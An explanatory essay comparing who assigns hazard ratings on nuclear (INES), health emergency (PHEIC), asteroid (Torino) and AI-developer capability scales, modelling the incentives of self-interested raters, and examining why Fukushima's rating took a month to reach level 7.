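# Who sets the number: self-assigned and independently assigned hazard ratings

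## What is a hazard rating, and who sets it?

A hazard rating expresses how serious a danger is as a single level on a published scale. Governments rate nuclear accidents from 0 to 7, astronomers rate threatening asteroids from 0 to 10, and AI companies grade their own models on, for example, whether they could help someone build a weapon. A rating is useful because it omits most of the detail, so a mayor or a journalist can repeat "level 5" without following the dose calculations behind it. A great deal therefore depends on who assigned the level, since people who use it this way are relying on that judgment.

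The rater is the person or body with authority to assign the level, even if someone else supplied the data. A rating is self-assigned when the rater runs, owns or is responsible for the hazard. It is independently assigned when the rater neither owns the hazard nor takes pay or direction from its owner. Few real ratings are purely one or the other, partly because setting a rating involves several tasks, and different parties often do them.

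### Four steps

Someone measures the hazard, someone matches the measurement to the scale's criteria, and someone declares the level. The consequences of that level range from a database entry to an evacuation, lost trade or a delayed product. A duty or cost that takes effect because of the declaration is called an attached obligation.

An Ebola epidemic in 2026 went through all four steps publicly. On 17 May the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, declared it a public health emergency of international concern, or PHEIC. The measurements came mainly from the two affected countries. According to WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the Democratic Republic of the Congo had eight laboratory-confirmed cases, 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths in one province, and Uganda had two confirmed cases in its capital, Kampala.

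Matching those numbers to the criteria took judgement. A PHEIC has to be an extraordinary event that endangers other states through international spread and calls for a coordinated international response. Only ten cases had been confirmed, but eight of the first 13 samples from the Congolese province had tested positive, which suggested a much larger outbreak than anyone had counted, and no approved vaccine or treatment existed for this species of the virus. WHO's Director-General therefore judged the event extraordinary. Both Kampala patients had travelled from the Congo, so the virus had clearly spread internationally. The declaration came with pages of advice, including exit screening at airports, no international travel for contacts of patients until 21 days after exposure, and a plea to all other countries to keep their borders open.

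The epidemic did turn out to be large. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) records 11,613 confirmed cases in the Congo by 17 November. The Director-General kept the emergency in force the next day.

In this case, two governments held most of the data, WHO's member states had written the criteria years earlier, and one official declared the level. Formal authority to declare a level can give less control than it appears to, because a party that controls the measurements can withhold them, and a party that writes the criteria can set the thresholds to suit itself.

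### Nuclear events: INES

The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) dates from 1990. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency convened experts to design it after several accidents in the 1980s drew international media attention. The IAEA's *INES The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009) defines seven levels: anomaly (1), incident (2), serious incident (3), accident with local consequences (4), accident with wider consequences (5), serious accident (6) and major accident (7). Events with no safety significance are rated 0. Each step up means roughly ten times the severity. A single death from radiation is rated 4, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States is rated 5, and Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7.

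To find the level, a rater considers the event in three areas and takes the highest result:

- **People and the environment.** For large accidents the measure is the quantity of radioactive material released, converted into an equivalent amount of iodine-131. The designers avoided using the doses people received, because a well-run evacuation keeps doses low and would make a bad accident look mild.
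- **Barriers and controls at the site.** This area catches events such as a reactor core that melts but stays inside its containment.
- **Defence in depth**, meaning the layers of protection that should stop one failure from becoming an accident. Near misses score here, and they can reach level 3 at most.

When the facts are incomplete, the rater should issue a provisional rating, normally based on what has happened so far rather than what might happen next. The rater then issues a final rating and explains any upgrade or downgrade.

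An INES level creates no formal obligations. States use the scale voluntarily, and IAEA's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES)* warns against using it to trigger emergency action or to compare countries' safety records. Almost 80 states have appointed a National Officer for the scale, and the IAEA encourages them to share information about any event rated level 2 or above.

When an accident happens at a nuclear plant, the operator normally reports it, a national authority assigns the level, and the IAEA circulates the rating. The operator's role varies by country. In Britain, the company that holds the site licence proposes the level. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *The Role of the UK International Nuclear & Radiological Event Scale (INES)* (2021) gives the final decision to the National Officer, an inspector at that regulator. The officer can impose a different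 level, but only as a last resort, after consulting the company and the chief inspector and notifying the government. An IAEA advisory committee reviews the events that countries post and tells a country's National Officer if it thinks a rating is wrong, but it cannot change the rating.

American operators have a smaller role in INES ratings. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not require its licensees to classify events on the scale, according to NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale*. Under NRC's *International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES) Participation* (2026), NRC staff rate each event and report those at level 2 or higher to the IAEA. An INES rating is therefore self-assigned in the sense that each country rates events on its own territory, but whether operators also rate their own events depends on the country.

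### Health emergencies: the PHEIC

WHO makes its declarations under the International Health Regulations, a treaty that member states amended in 2024. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) sets out the changes. A state must assess health events on its territory and, if an event might qualify as a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The Director-General then consults that state about a preliminary finding. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the question goes to an Emergency Committee of outside experts. The affected state may present its case to the committee but may not ask it to postpone the meeting.

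For years the scale had only two levels, emergency and no emergency. The 2024 amendments added a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for emergencies caused by a communicable disease. The disease must also be spreading widely across several states, overwhelming their health systems and causing substantial social or economic disruption, or be at high risk of doing so. It must also need rapid international action that involves whole governments.

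The Director-General decides whether to declare a PHEIC, on the advice of a committee. Dolea's *Current practice in implementing the IHR provisions*, a presentation from WHO's secretariat, cites the rule that gives the Director-General the final determination. It also describes how, in July 2022, the Director-General declared a PHEIC over mpox, a viral disease then spreading in many countries, even though the committee could not reach a consensus. In May 2026 the Director-General declared a PHEIC over Ebola before convening a committee. In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, the Director-General said that no one in the post had done this before. The committee met on 19 May and agreed with the declaration.

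After a declaration, the Director-General must issue states temporary recommendations, which lapse after three months unless renewed. Under the amended treaty, WHO must also work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and other supplies.

### Asteroids: the Torino scale

The Torino scale runs from 0 to 10 and combines the probability that an asteroid will hit the Earth with the energy of the impact, which depends heavily on the asteroid's size. Deen and Lam (2026) call the scale "semi-arbitrary" in *2024 YR4*, but its inputs are numbers. An object less than about 20 metres across is rated 0 however likely it is to hit. One about a hundred metres across was rated 1 in 2025, when its odds of hitting were only 1 in 8,300.

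Nearly every object on the astronomers' lists is rated 0. A handful reach 1 each year and then drop back as new observations narrow down their orbits. Before 2024, only two had gone higher. Apophis spent a week at level 4 in 2004, and another object spent three months at level 2 in 2006. Asteroid 2024 YR4 later reached 3.

A centre at NASA, another at the European Space Agency, and a service called NEODyS do much of the computing. Low levels mean that an object deserves little attention from scientists and the public. A higher level puts pressure on observatories to observe the object again, but does not by itself trigger an evacuation or a spacecraft launch.

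### AI models: capability thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in an AI developer's safety framework, at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared twelve companies' frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found such thresholds in nine. These most often covered biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research.

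OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each area it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention when connected to the right equipment. OpenAI commits to having safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

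Matching a case to a level takes much more judgment when the level is defined by words like "meaningful" than when it is defined by a quantity of iodine-131. Some developers want that flexibility, including Microsoft, which grades models as low, medium, high or critical and defends qualitative thresholds as more flexible while the science of AI risk is young. xAI and the coding company Magic rely more on numerical test scores.

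### The four systems side by side

| | INES | PHEIC | Torino scale | AI capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the scale | Experts convened by the IAEA and the OECD's nuclear agency | WHO's member states, by treaty | Astronomers | Each developer, for itself |
| Who holds the data | The operator first, then the national authority | The affected state, then WHO | Observatories and computing centres in many countries | The developer |
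| Who declares the level | A national authority | WHO's Director-General | The computing centres | The developer |
| Who can overrule | In Britain the National Officer can overrule the operator; the IAEA's committee only advises the state | Nobody formally; the affected state can argue its case and propose an end to the emergency | Nobody formally; another centre can publish a different result | The developer's own leadership or board |
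| What the level triggers | Publicity; at level 2 and above, a request to share the event internationally | Temporary recommendations, WHO support, help with access to supplies | More observation and public attention | Safeguards, and possibly a delay or halt |

The AI column stands out because one party, the developer, fills almost all of it. The code of practice under the European Union's AI Act requires its signatories to define measurable tiers of risk, and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but both still let the developer choose the thresholds. AI ratings also have the most direct obligations attached, so a developer that sets a high level must meet the obligations that come with it.

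The systems also differ in timing. INES mostly rates events that have already happened. A Torino level concerns a possible future impact, and further telescope observations usually settle whether it will occur. An AI threshold concerns what a model could do if misused. If the safeguards work and no harm follows, the absence of harm alone does not show whether the high rating was correct.

### Degrees of independence

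Hazard ratings range from self-assigned to independent. A rater's place in that range depends on its stake in the result, its control over the data, who pays it, and its power to publish.

An AI developer has an obvious stake in the rating it assigns, since a High rating can delay a product. Britain's National Officer has a weaker stake. The officer is not responsible for the plant, and the role is separate from the regulator's ordinary duties at nuclear sites, but the officer represents the country whose accident is being rated. No one owns an asteroid, but a centre that raises a false alarm about one can damage its reputation, so a rater with no owner to please may still care what the rating is.

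Relying on others for data can cancel out a good score on the first test. To check a rating, the British officer has to ask the company in writing for its justification, and the regulator's template letter gives it two weeks to reply. WHO depends heavily on what governments tell it. It can offer to help investigate, and if the government refuses, it should share what it knows with other states if the danger justifies it. Asteroid data are far more open. Deen, who has no institutional affiliation, and Lam searched old survey images for 2024 YR4 and calculated a possible orbit themselves, though they had to ask one survey team for unreleased pictures.

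Pay matters because even an honest rater can hope for the next contract. A laboratory that a developer hires to test its model is less independent than a public body with its own budget, even if both run the same tests. WHO is an awkward case because the states whose outbreaks it rates are also its members and help to fund it.

A rater also needs to be able to publish an unwelcome rating. British operators cannot post to the IAEA's system themselves. The National Officer does so after the responsible government department has checked the draft for factual errors. In the United States, a level 0 or 1 rating that has attracted international interest goes to the NRC's commissioners for three working days before it leaves the agency, a step the directive does not require for higher levels. WHO is more restricted because, with some exceptions, it may not make what an affected state has reported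 in confidence generally available to other states until the Director-General has declared an emergency.

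## Why would the owner of a hazard rate it differently from an outsider?

Two honest raters can look at the same evidence and agree on how likely a disaster is, yet declare it at different times, because they stand to lose different amounts by being wrong. A small model of the decision shows how far apart those times can be.

### When to declare

Suppose that declaring a high level costs K in evacuation, lost trade or product delays, whether or not the hazard is real. The declaration avoids harm worth L, but only if the hazard is real. If p is the probability that the hazard is real, declaring avoids pL of harm on average. Society as a whole gains from declaring when pL exceeds K, which is when p exceeds K/L. With K at $20 million and L at $1,000 million, that threshold is 2%.

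An owner that declares a hazard pays all of K, because its plant closes or its product is delayed, but most of the harm would fall on other people. If the owner bears only a share s of the harm, it gains from declaring only when p exceeds K/(sL). An owner that bears a tenth of the harm (s = 0.1) compares the same $20 million cost with a $100 million loss, so its threshold is 20%. At a probability of 10%, declaring would spare society $100 million of harm on average, but the owner would have borne only $10 million of that, which is less than the $20 million cost, so it does not declare.

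Evidence usually arrives in pieces, so a higher threshold delays the declaration. Suppose the estimate is 1.5% on the first day and doubles daily, to 3%, 6%, 12% and 24% on day 5. Someone weighing everybody's costs declares on day 2, and the owner declares on day 5. The length of this delay doesn't depend on K or L. Crossing a tenfold gap takes a little over three doublings, so if the estimate doubled every month instead, the owner would be more than three months late.

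If the owner's share of the harm, s, is below 0.02, the formula gives a threshold above 100%, so the owner never declares, even when it is certain. An owner that pays only a share c of the cost has a threshold of cK/(sL). If c equals s, the threshold returns to 2% and the bias disappears. The bias comes from a mismatch between the two shares, which owning a hazard usually creates.

### Reasonable waiting and stalling

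The 2% threshold is right only if the rater must decide now or never. Often the rater can wait a day for a better measurement. Suppose the probability is 5%, a test tomorrow will settle the question, and a day's delay would make it too late to prevent a tenth of the avoidable harm, or $100 million. Declaring today costs $20 million either way. Waiting costs nothing in 19 cases out of 20 and $120 million in the other (the $20 million declaration plus the $100 million in harm), an average of $6 million. Everyone is therefore better off waiting, even though 5% is well above the threshold.

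At 20%, the same calculation favors declaring at once, because waiting would cost society $24 million on average. But the owner counts only $10 million of the $100 million that would be lost through the delay. It therefore estimates that waiting would cost $6 million on average, and it waits.

At 5%, a conscientious rater and a self-interested one both delay and can give the same honest reason, so an observer who sees only the delay cannot tell them apart. The observer can learn more from whether the rater said beforehand which result it was waiting for, and whether it holds back reassuring results for as long as alarming ones.

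### Outsiders have thresholds too

An outsider typically pays little of K and bears little of L, so it mostly risks blame. Suppose a false alarm harms the outsider by f, through lost reputation, and a missed event harms it by m. The expected harm is then pm from staying silent and (1 − p)f from declaring, so the outsider declares once p exceeds f/(f + m).

If the public blames the outsider only for missed events, its threshold is zero and it declares a hazard at the slightest chance of harm; if the public blames it only for false alarms, it declares one only when harm is certain. Equal blame for both mistakes gives a threshold of 50%, which makes the outsider wait longer than the self-interested owner. To lower the outsider's threshold to 2%, the public would have to blame it 49 times as heavily for a missed event as for a false alarm.

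| Who decides | Threshold | Declares on |
|---|---|---|
| Someone weighing everybody's costs | 2% | Day 2 |
| Owner bearing a tenth of the harm | 20% | Day 5 |
| Outsider who takes blame only for missed events | Just above 0% | Day 1 |
| Outsider who takes equal blame for both mistakes | 50% | Day 7 |
| Outsider who takes blame only for false alarms | 100% | Never, short of certainty |

An independent rater's bias differs from the owner's, but the rating may still be inaccurate. An outsider can also take on the owner's bias, as pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat did when the factories they inspected chose and paid them.

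### Motives to rate too high

A declaration can also bring the owner a gain, G, which lowers the owner's threshold for declaring to (K − G)/(sL). With G at $19 million, the owner in the example declares at 1%, half the level that would be best for society. If G is larger than K, the owner declares regardless of the evidence.

One such gain is publicity. An AI developer that announces its model is dangerously capable also advertises the model's capability, and any rules that follow may weigh more heavily on smaller competitors. Another gain is resources. A ministry that declares an emergency can ask for money and supplies it would not otherwise get, and an observatory that finds a threatening asteroid has a better claim to telescope time. Officials may also want protection from blame. An official who would lose their job over a missed disaster, but would pay nothing towards an evacuation,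 is in the same position as the outsider in the table who declares on day 1.

A high rating from an owner is therefore not always an admission against its own interest. That depends on who bears K and who receives G, so the answer can differ between two people in the same organisation.

### How much an interested party can convey

The public usually knows that an owner has a stake, and discounts what the owner says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most theories of this situation into those in which the informed party can say anything and those in which it can withhold facts but not misstate them.

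Much of the first family builds on *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). In its model, a sender who knows something sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk, because the sender gives up nothing by sending the message and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender, however precise its knowledge, reports only which of several broad bands the truth lies in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) later corrected part of the proof without overturning the theorem.

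A standard example in Sobel's *Cheap Talk* (2007) is easily adapted to hazards. In the hazard version, severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The public wants its reaction to match the severity, and the owner wants a reaction 0.1 weaker. If the public believed exact figures, an owner facing a severity of 0.6 would report 0.5. The public would learn to add 0.1, the owner would lower its figures further, and the exact figures would soon mean nothing.

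Owners can still rate hazards truthfully if there are only two broad levels. If "low" covers everything up to 0.7 and "high" covers the rest, the public, knowing only the level, reacts at the middle of the band, which is 0.35 for low and 0.85 for high. An owner at exactly 0.7 would like a reaction of 0.6, which is equally far from both. Owners below 0.7 prefer the reaction to "low" and owners above it prefer the reaction to "high", so each reports the true level. An owner above 0.7 could still understate the hazard, but because the levels are so broad, this would lower the public's reaction more than the owner wants.

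The number of believable levels falls as the owner's bias grows. If the owner wants a reaction weaker by only 0.02, five levels can be believable. At 0.25 or more, only one can, which is the same as having no rating. An owner with a large stake may therefore use a scale with many levels and still convey very little. High ratings are also more informative than low ones. In the two-level example, "high" narrows the severity to a range 0.3 wide, compared with 0.7 for "low".

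Vagueness hurts the owner too. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the outcome with the most bands if they chose before the sender learned the facts. An owner can thus have a selfish reason to hand its ratings to someone the public will believe. But similar interests alone do not produce trust. Sobel points out that there is always another stable outcome, called babbling, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to make any message informative.

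### What silence gives away

The public seems better off when it can check what the owner tells it. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and cannot lie about it, but may say nothing. If the seller says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" assumes there are exactly six. Since buyers assume the lowest number consistent with what the seller says, the seller does best to give the true number.

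*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data about a product. The buyer's extreme scepticism forces the salesman to disclose everything relevant. By the same logic, the plant with the best safety reading publishes it, the plant with the next best publishes to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on until silence identifies the worst plant. A regulator would then hardly need to demand the readings.

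In practice, owners often stay silent, and the theory's assumptions help explain why. One assumption is that checking a claim costs almost nothing. Grossman contrasts the number of oranges in a box, which anyone can count, with a promise that a product will make the buyer happy. An AI developer's finding that its model gives novices no "meaningful" help with a weapon is closer to the promise, because it is harder to check than a count.

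The argument also requires the public to know that the owner has something to disclose. Milgrom acknowledged that the model in effect lets the buyer verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". If the owner might not have run the test, an owner with bad results can stay silent and pass for one with no results. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, used this kind of doubt to explain why managers withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move their company's share price. In Dye's later model, presented in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures*, firms withhold less when investors are more likely to know whether a firm has received any information. An owner can also exploit this doubt by not running the test. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, cite earlier theory in which sellers avoid collecting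 data on quality so that nobody can later demand it.

Even when checks are easy and the owner is well informed, people may not be suspicious enough of an owner who discloses nothing. Jin and colleagues tested this on 324 people in a laboratory. In each of 45 rounds, a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and chose whether to reveal it, but could not lie. A receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when receivers guessed high. In theory, everyone with a 2 or more should reveal it. About 95% of senders with a 4 or 5 did so, but most senders with a 2 hid it and earned more by doing so, because receivers guessed too high when they were told nothing.

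Play eventually matched the theory only in the version where participants swapped roles at random and learned the hidden number after every round. Showing some participants overall statistics late in the session on how often senders had revealed each number did not have that effect. The stakes and setting were artificial, but the finding is discouraging for hazard ratings, because major accidents are rare and the public seldom learns what an owner chose not to disclose.

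An owner with many test results can also hide the bad ones by reporting only a few. Milgrom considered a salesman with many pieces of data and a buyer who can take in only a few of them. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, so the buyer should assume that everything left out is no better than the worst item shown. Readers of a self-assigned rating see only the level, so they have good reason to ask which tests the owner left out.

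### Making it pay to report

A government can also change the owner's calculation directly, by fining concealment. In the threshold model, the owner ignores $900 million of the $1,000 million of harm. If concealing a real hazard led to an average fine of $900 million, the owner's threshold would drop back to 2%. But a regulator that catches only half of all concealments would have to set the fine at $1,800 million, which is more than the total harm and more than many companies could pay.

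In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) studied a system in which people who report their own harmful acts pay a known penalty, and people who don't report are penalized only if they are caught. Suppose a company faces a 10% chance of a $10 million fine for a leak. Its expected fine is $1 million, so it will report the leak if the fine for reporting is slightly less than that. It still expects to pay about as much, so the deterrent hardly weakens. Kaplow and Shavell point out that self-reporting saves the authority the effort of finding those who report, and spares those who report the risk of a much larger penalty.

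This works best for facts that the owner plainly knows, like a leak. A hazard rating also involves judgement, and an owner that privately estimated the probability at 15% can later claim that its estimate was a reasonable 1%. A court can punish a company for hiding a reading much more easily than for choosing level 3 when others would have chosen level 4.

### The case for letting owners rate

The best argument for self-assigned ratings is that the owner knows more and learns it sooner. Reactor operators see their instrument readings before any ministry does. An AI developer can test a model months before outsiders have access to it, and its engineers know which test results to distrust. Partly for this reason, regulators let large banks use their own models to measure the risk of their loans.

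This head start can outweigh a large bias. In the example where the estimate doubles daily, an outsider who uses the ideal 2% threshold but receives the data four days late will declare on day 6, a day after the self-interested owner.

The owner still has a stake in the rating when an outsider assigns it. The owner becomes the sender in a game of cheap talk, and the outsider becomes the receiver. In the example with two believable levels, an owner that could set the public's reaction itself would always make it too weak by 0.1. An unbiased outsider that knew only whether the owner had said "low" or "high" would choose 0.35 or 0.85, and would miss the right reaction by about 0.15 on average. To do better than the owner, the outsider needs its own measurements or the power to make the owner hand over the raw readings.

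## Why did Fukushima take a month to reach level 7?

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out the power for its cooling systems. The cores of three reactors overheated and melted. Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which regulated the plant, rated the accident 4 on the INES scale on 12 March, 5 on 18 March and 7, the highest level, on 12 April. Most of the radioactive material had escaped about four weeks before the level 7 rating.

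NISA had a stake in the rating because it oversaw the plant's safety and belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which promoted nuclear power. The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), a panel of experts outside that ministry, made its own estimates of the release but had no authority to set the level. Its estimates can therefore be used to check NISA's rating.

### From level 3 to level 5

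The director of NISA's nuclear incident office made all the provisional ratings. Under the procedure in NISA's *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), a subcommittee of specialists sets the official level once investigators have found the causes and confirmed measures to prevent a repeat. Japan's Ministry of the Environment's *International Nuclear Event Scale (INES)*, a later reference page, still lists the level 7 rating as provisional.

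On the afternoon of 11 March, the plant's operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), told NISA that it could no longer inject water with the emergency cooling systems. The director gave this a first rating of 3, the maximum under defence in depth, the INES area for failed safeguards.

Level 4 followed on 12 March under a different area of the scale, barriers and controls at the site. It required fuel damage that let more than 0.1% of the core's radioactive content escape from the fuel. Dalton (2011), in *Radiation Leak At Fukushima-Daiichi Rated INES Level 4*, reported that radiation at the plant's boundary had passed the legal limit, but that Japan's report to the IAEA gave no measurements. A hydrogen explosion that day suggested much worse damage, but level 5 required more than several percent to have escaped, and the director had no data showing that.

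On 14 and 15 March TEPCO told NISA that it estimated tens of percent of the fuel in the three reactors to be damaged. The director at first disregarded this estimate because the share of fuel damaged is not the same as the share of radioactive material released from it. By 18 March the director was treating TEPCO's report as evidence, together with a second explosion, the sound of a third, and a jump in radiation at the site, and declared level 5 on that basis. *Fukushima-Daiichi Events Provisionally Rated INES Level 5* (Dalton, 2011) reports that some readings were unavailable because instruments had failed.

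NISA rated reactors 1, 2 and 3 separately, each at level 5. For the remaining INES area, people and the environment, it wrote "TBD" (to be determined). Core damage can justify a rating of 5 at most. Levels 6 and 7 depend entirely on effects outside the plant, which in a reactor accident means the amount of radioactive material released. Even with three melted cores, the rating therefore could not rise above 5 until someone estimated the release.

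### Calculating the release

The release is measured in terabecquerels (TBq), each equal to a trillion radioactive decays per second. To convert a release into its iodine-131 equivalent, the INES manual multiplies the amount of each substance by a factor based on the dose it gives people. The factor is 40 for caesium-137, which lasts for decades, whereas iodine-131 mostly decays within weeks.

NISA's estimates, in METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011), were 130,000 TBq of iodine-131 and 6,100 TBq of caesium-137. The conversion is:

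130,000 + (40 × 6,100) = 130,000 + 244,000 = 374,000 TBq

NISA rounded this to 370,000 terabecquerels. Level 7 begins at "several tens of thousands" of terabecquerels, which the IAEA manual suggests treating as 50,000, and level 6 begins at about 5,000. NISA's figure was more than seven times the level 7 boundary. Level 5 would have been correct only if that figure was about 75 times too high.

The NSC estimated a release of 630,000 TBq by working backwards from radioactivity measured in the environment, whereas NISA had used a computer model of conditions inside the reactors. The two estimates differ by a factor of less than two, which matters little on a scale where each level covers a factor of ten. Later estimates varied more, but all remained far above the level 7 boundary.

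| Estimate | Iodine-131 (TBq) | Caesium-137 (TBq) | Iodine equivalent (TBq) | Multiple of the level 7 boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NISA, April 2011 | 130,000 | 6,100 | 370,000 | 7 |
| NSC, April 2011 | 150,000 | 12,000 | 630,000 | 13 |
| NISA, June 2011 | 160,000 | 15,000 | 770,000 | 15 |
| NISA, February 2012 | 150,000 | 8,200 | 480,000 | 10 |
| TEPCO, May 2012 | 500,000 | 10,000 | 900,000 | 18 |
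| Chernobyl, for comparison | 1,800,000 | 85,000 | 5,200,000 | 104 |

Chernobyl and Fukushima share a level only because the scale stops at 7. If it continued, with each level starting at ten times the release of the one before, level 8 would begin at 500,000 TBq and level 9 at 5 million. Chernobyl would then be a 9, and Fukushima would be a 7 on NISA's April figure or an 8 on the NSC's. When NISA announced the upgrade, it pointed out that the release was about a tenth of Chernobyl's.

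### When did the data support level 7?

The release passed the level 7 threshold in mid-March. Kenkichi Hirose, a Cabinet Office adviser who worked on the NSC's estimate, said that emissions rose sharply on 15 and 16 March, after an explosion damaged reactor 2 (Hiroshima Peace Media Center, *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*, 2011). Nobody had a usable measurement of the total release at that point, so a level 7 rating on 16 March would have been a guess.

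About a week later, on 23 March, the NSC published results from SPEEDI, a computer system that forecasts how radioactive material spreads. To run it, the NSC had to estimate how much iodine was leaving the plant each hour. *Radiation from Fukushima exceeds Three Mile Island*, a newspaper article, added up those hourly rates from the morning of 12 March to midnight on 23 March and got a total of 30,000 to 110,000 TBq.

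The top of that range is clearly level 7. The bottom, 30,000 TBq, would be level 6 on iodine alone. Because of the multiplier, just 500 TBq of caesium-137 would have raised the total to the 50,000 TBq boundary for level 7. If caesium escaped in the proportion NISA later estimated, there would have been about 1,400 TBq of it, for a total of roughly 86,000. The figures therefore supported level 7 from about 24 March, 19 days before NISA declared it. Even the lowest figure, without caesium, required level 6, so by then level 5 was no longer a reasonable reading of the NSC's figures.

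In late March, members of the NSC reportedly told the government's chief spokesman, Yukio Edano, that the accident was a level 7, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center editorial *Resolve needed for protracted struggle at “Level 7” Fukushima plant*.

Outsiders had rated the accident higher than NISA even earlier. According to *Was Fukushima Rated Correctly on INES?* (Merrifield, 2011), France's nuclear regulator, ASN, argued for level 5 or 6 on 14 March, when Japan's rating was 4. According to *more on level 7* (justarepeater, 2011), a blog's copy of a Japanese newspaper report, ASN had rated the accident level 6 by mid-March, and the Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, rated it 6 or 7. In late March, a study commissioned by Greenpeace rated it level 7, based on estimates of the iodine and caesium released.

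These early ratings were closer to the final level than NISA's, but they were not all better supported. ASN gave its first view a day before the largest releases began, so if it had level 6 in mind, it was partly predicting. Under INES, raters are supposed to judge what has happened so far. A foreign agency also risked less by being wrong, since its rating was only an opinion and would not go into the IAEA's system as Japan's rating. The Greenpeace study had stronger support, because release figures were available by late March.

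### Was the information missing?

NISA said the rating took a month because it lacked reliable data. Its spokesman, Hidehiko Nishiyama, blamed slow monitoring results. The Italian news site Blitz Quotidiano quoted him as saying that the agency avoided statements until it was certain of its data, and that it announced the rating once it could check the figures in two different ways.

Much of this is true. On 17 March the director asked a government technical body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), to model the reactors. JNES's preliminary results could have been used to calculate the total release, but many of the plant readings the model needed were missing. The director decided the results were too unreliable to use for a rating.

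The events of April make the explanation less convincing. The NSC was preparing to publish its release estimate, which was far above the level 7 boundary. Hirose gave the figure to NISA and proposed that NISA announce a rating at the same time. The director asked JNES again for its number and learned that it was also several hundred thousand terabecquerels. JNES staff warned that the number was still not accurate enough for an INES rating, but the director used it because it was close to the NSC's.

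NISA now had a second estimate that agreed with its first, although the people who did the modelling still did not consider it good enough. Another official body was also about to publish an estimate of a level 7 release while NISA's own rating stood at 5. The agreement was a good scientific reason to upgrade, and the coming publication was a good political one. Because both arrived together, it is hard to say which persuaded the director. But NISA could have tried the same comparison in late March, when the NSC already had its hourly iodine figures.

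NISA was also stricter than the scale required. Provisional ratings exist for large releases that nobody can yet measure accurately, and the IAEA manual calls for an initial estimate in these cases. The manual defines the levels without precise numbers because early estimates can only be approximate. An estimate that might be wrong by a factor of three can be good enough to choose between levels a factor of ten apart, even though it is poor evidence for setting an evacuation zone.

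Missing data is therefore a good explanation for the first 12 days or so and a weak one for the next 19.

### Did separate ratings for each reactor matter?

On 18 March NISA rated each reactor as a separate event. On 12 April it combined reactors 1, 2 and 3 into one event (Dalton, 2011, *Fukushima-Daiichi INES Rating Increased To Level 7*) and left reactor 4, which had no fuel in its core, at level 3. Splitting an accident into parts can lower its rating, since each part releases less radioactive material than the whole.

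Rating the three reactors separately lowered the figure for each, but not by enough to explain a level 5. If they released 370,000 TBq in total, at least one must have released 123,000 TBq or more, which is enough for level 7 on its own. Even with the lowest March estimate, about 86,000 TBq including caesium, at least one reactor must have released about 29,000 TBq, which is enough for level 6.

Rating each reactor separately did make the release column harder to fill in. Instruments in the surrounding countryside can measure the radioactive material that reaches them, but can't identify which reactor it came from. According to the event report reproduced by the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre on nuclear energy, NISA could not specify how much each reactor had released. Getting the data needed for separate ratings could have taken a long time. NISA solved the problem in April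 by treating the three reactors as one accident, which it could have done in March.

### Was it NISA's ministry?

NISA was part of the ministry that promotes nuclear power, so it had an obvious motive to keep the rating low. Its split with the NSC is consistent with that motive. According to a newspaper report copied by justarepeater, NSC commissioner Seiji Shiroya said after the upgrade that the accident had earlier looked as if it might be a level 7, but "it's the agency that makes the call".

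Still, nothing in the known sequence of decisions suggests that anyone at the ministry told the director to choose a lower level, and the director gave technical reasons at each step. The NSC, an expert panel outside METI, could have published its own estimate of the total in March, whether or not NISA changed its rating, but it also waited until April. NISA's position may have made its staff more cautious about bad news, but it cannot explain the NSC's delay.

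### Was it fear of alarm?

The most direct evidence of motive comes from Shiroya, a commissioner quoted in The New York Times' *Japan on defense over disaster* (2011). Shiroya first blamed the delay in releasing data on large margins of error in the early computer models. Shiroya then added that some foreigners had fled Japan when there seemed to be little risk, and that if level 7 had been declared immediately, "we could have triggered a panicked reaction". On the same day, Prime Minister Naoto Kan denied that the government had hidden anything.

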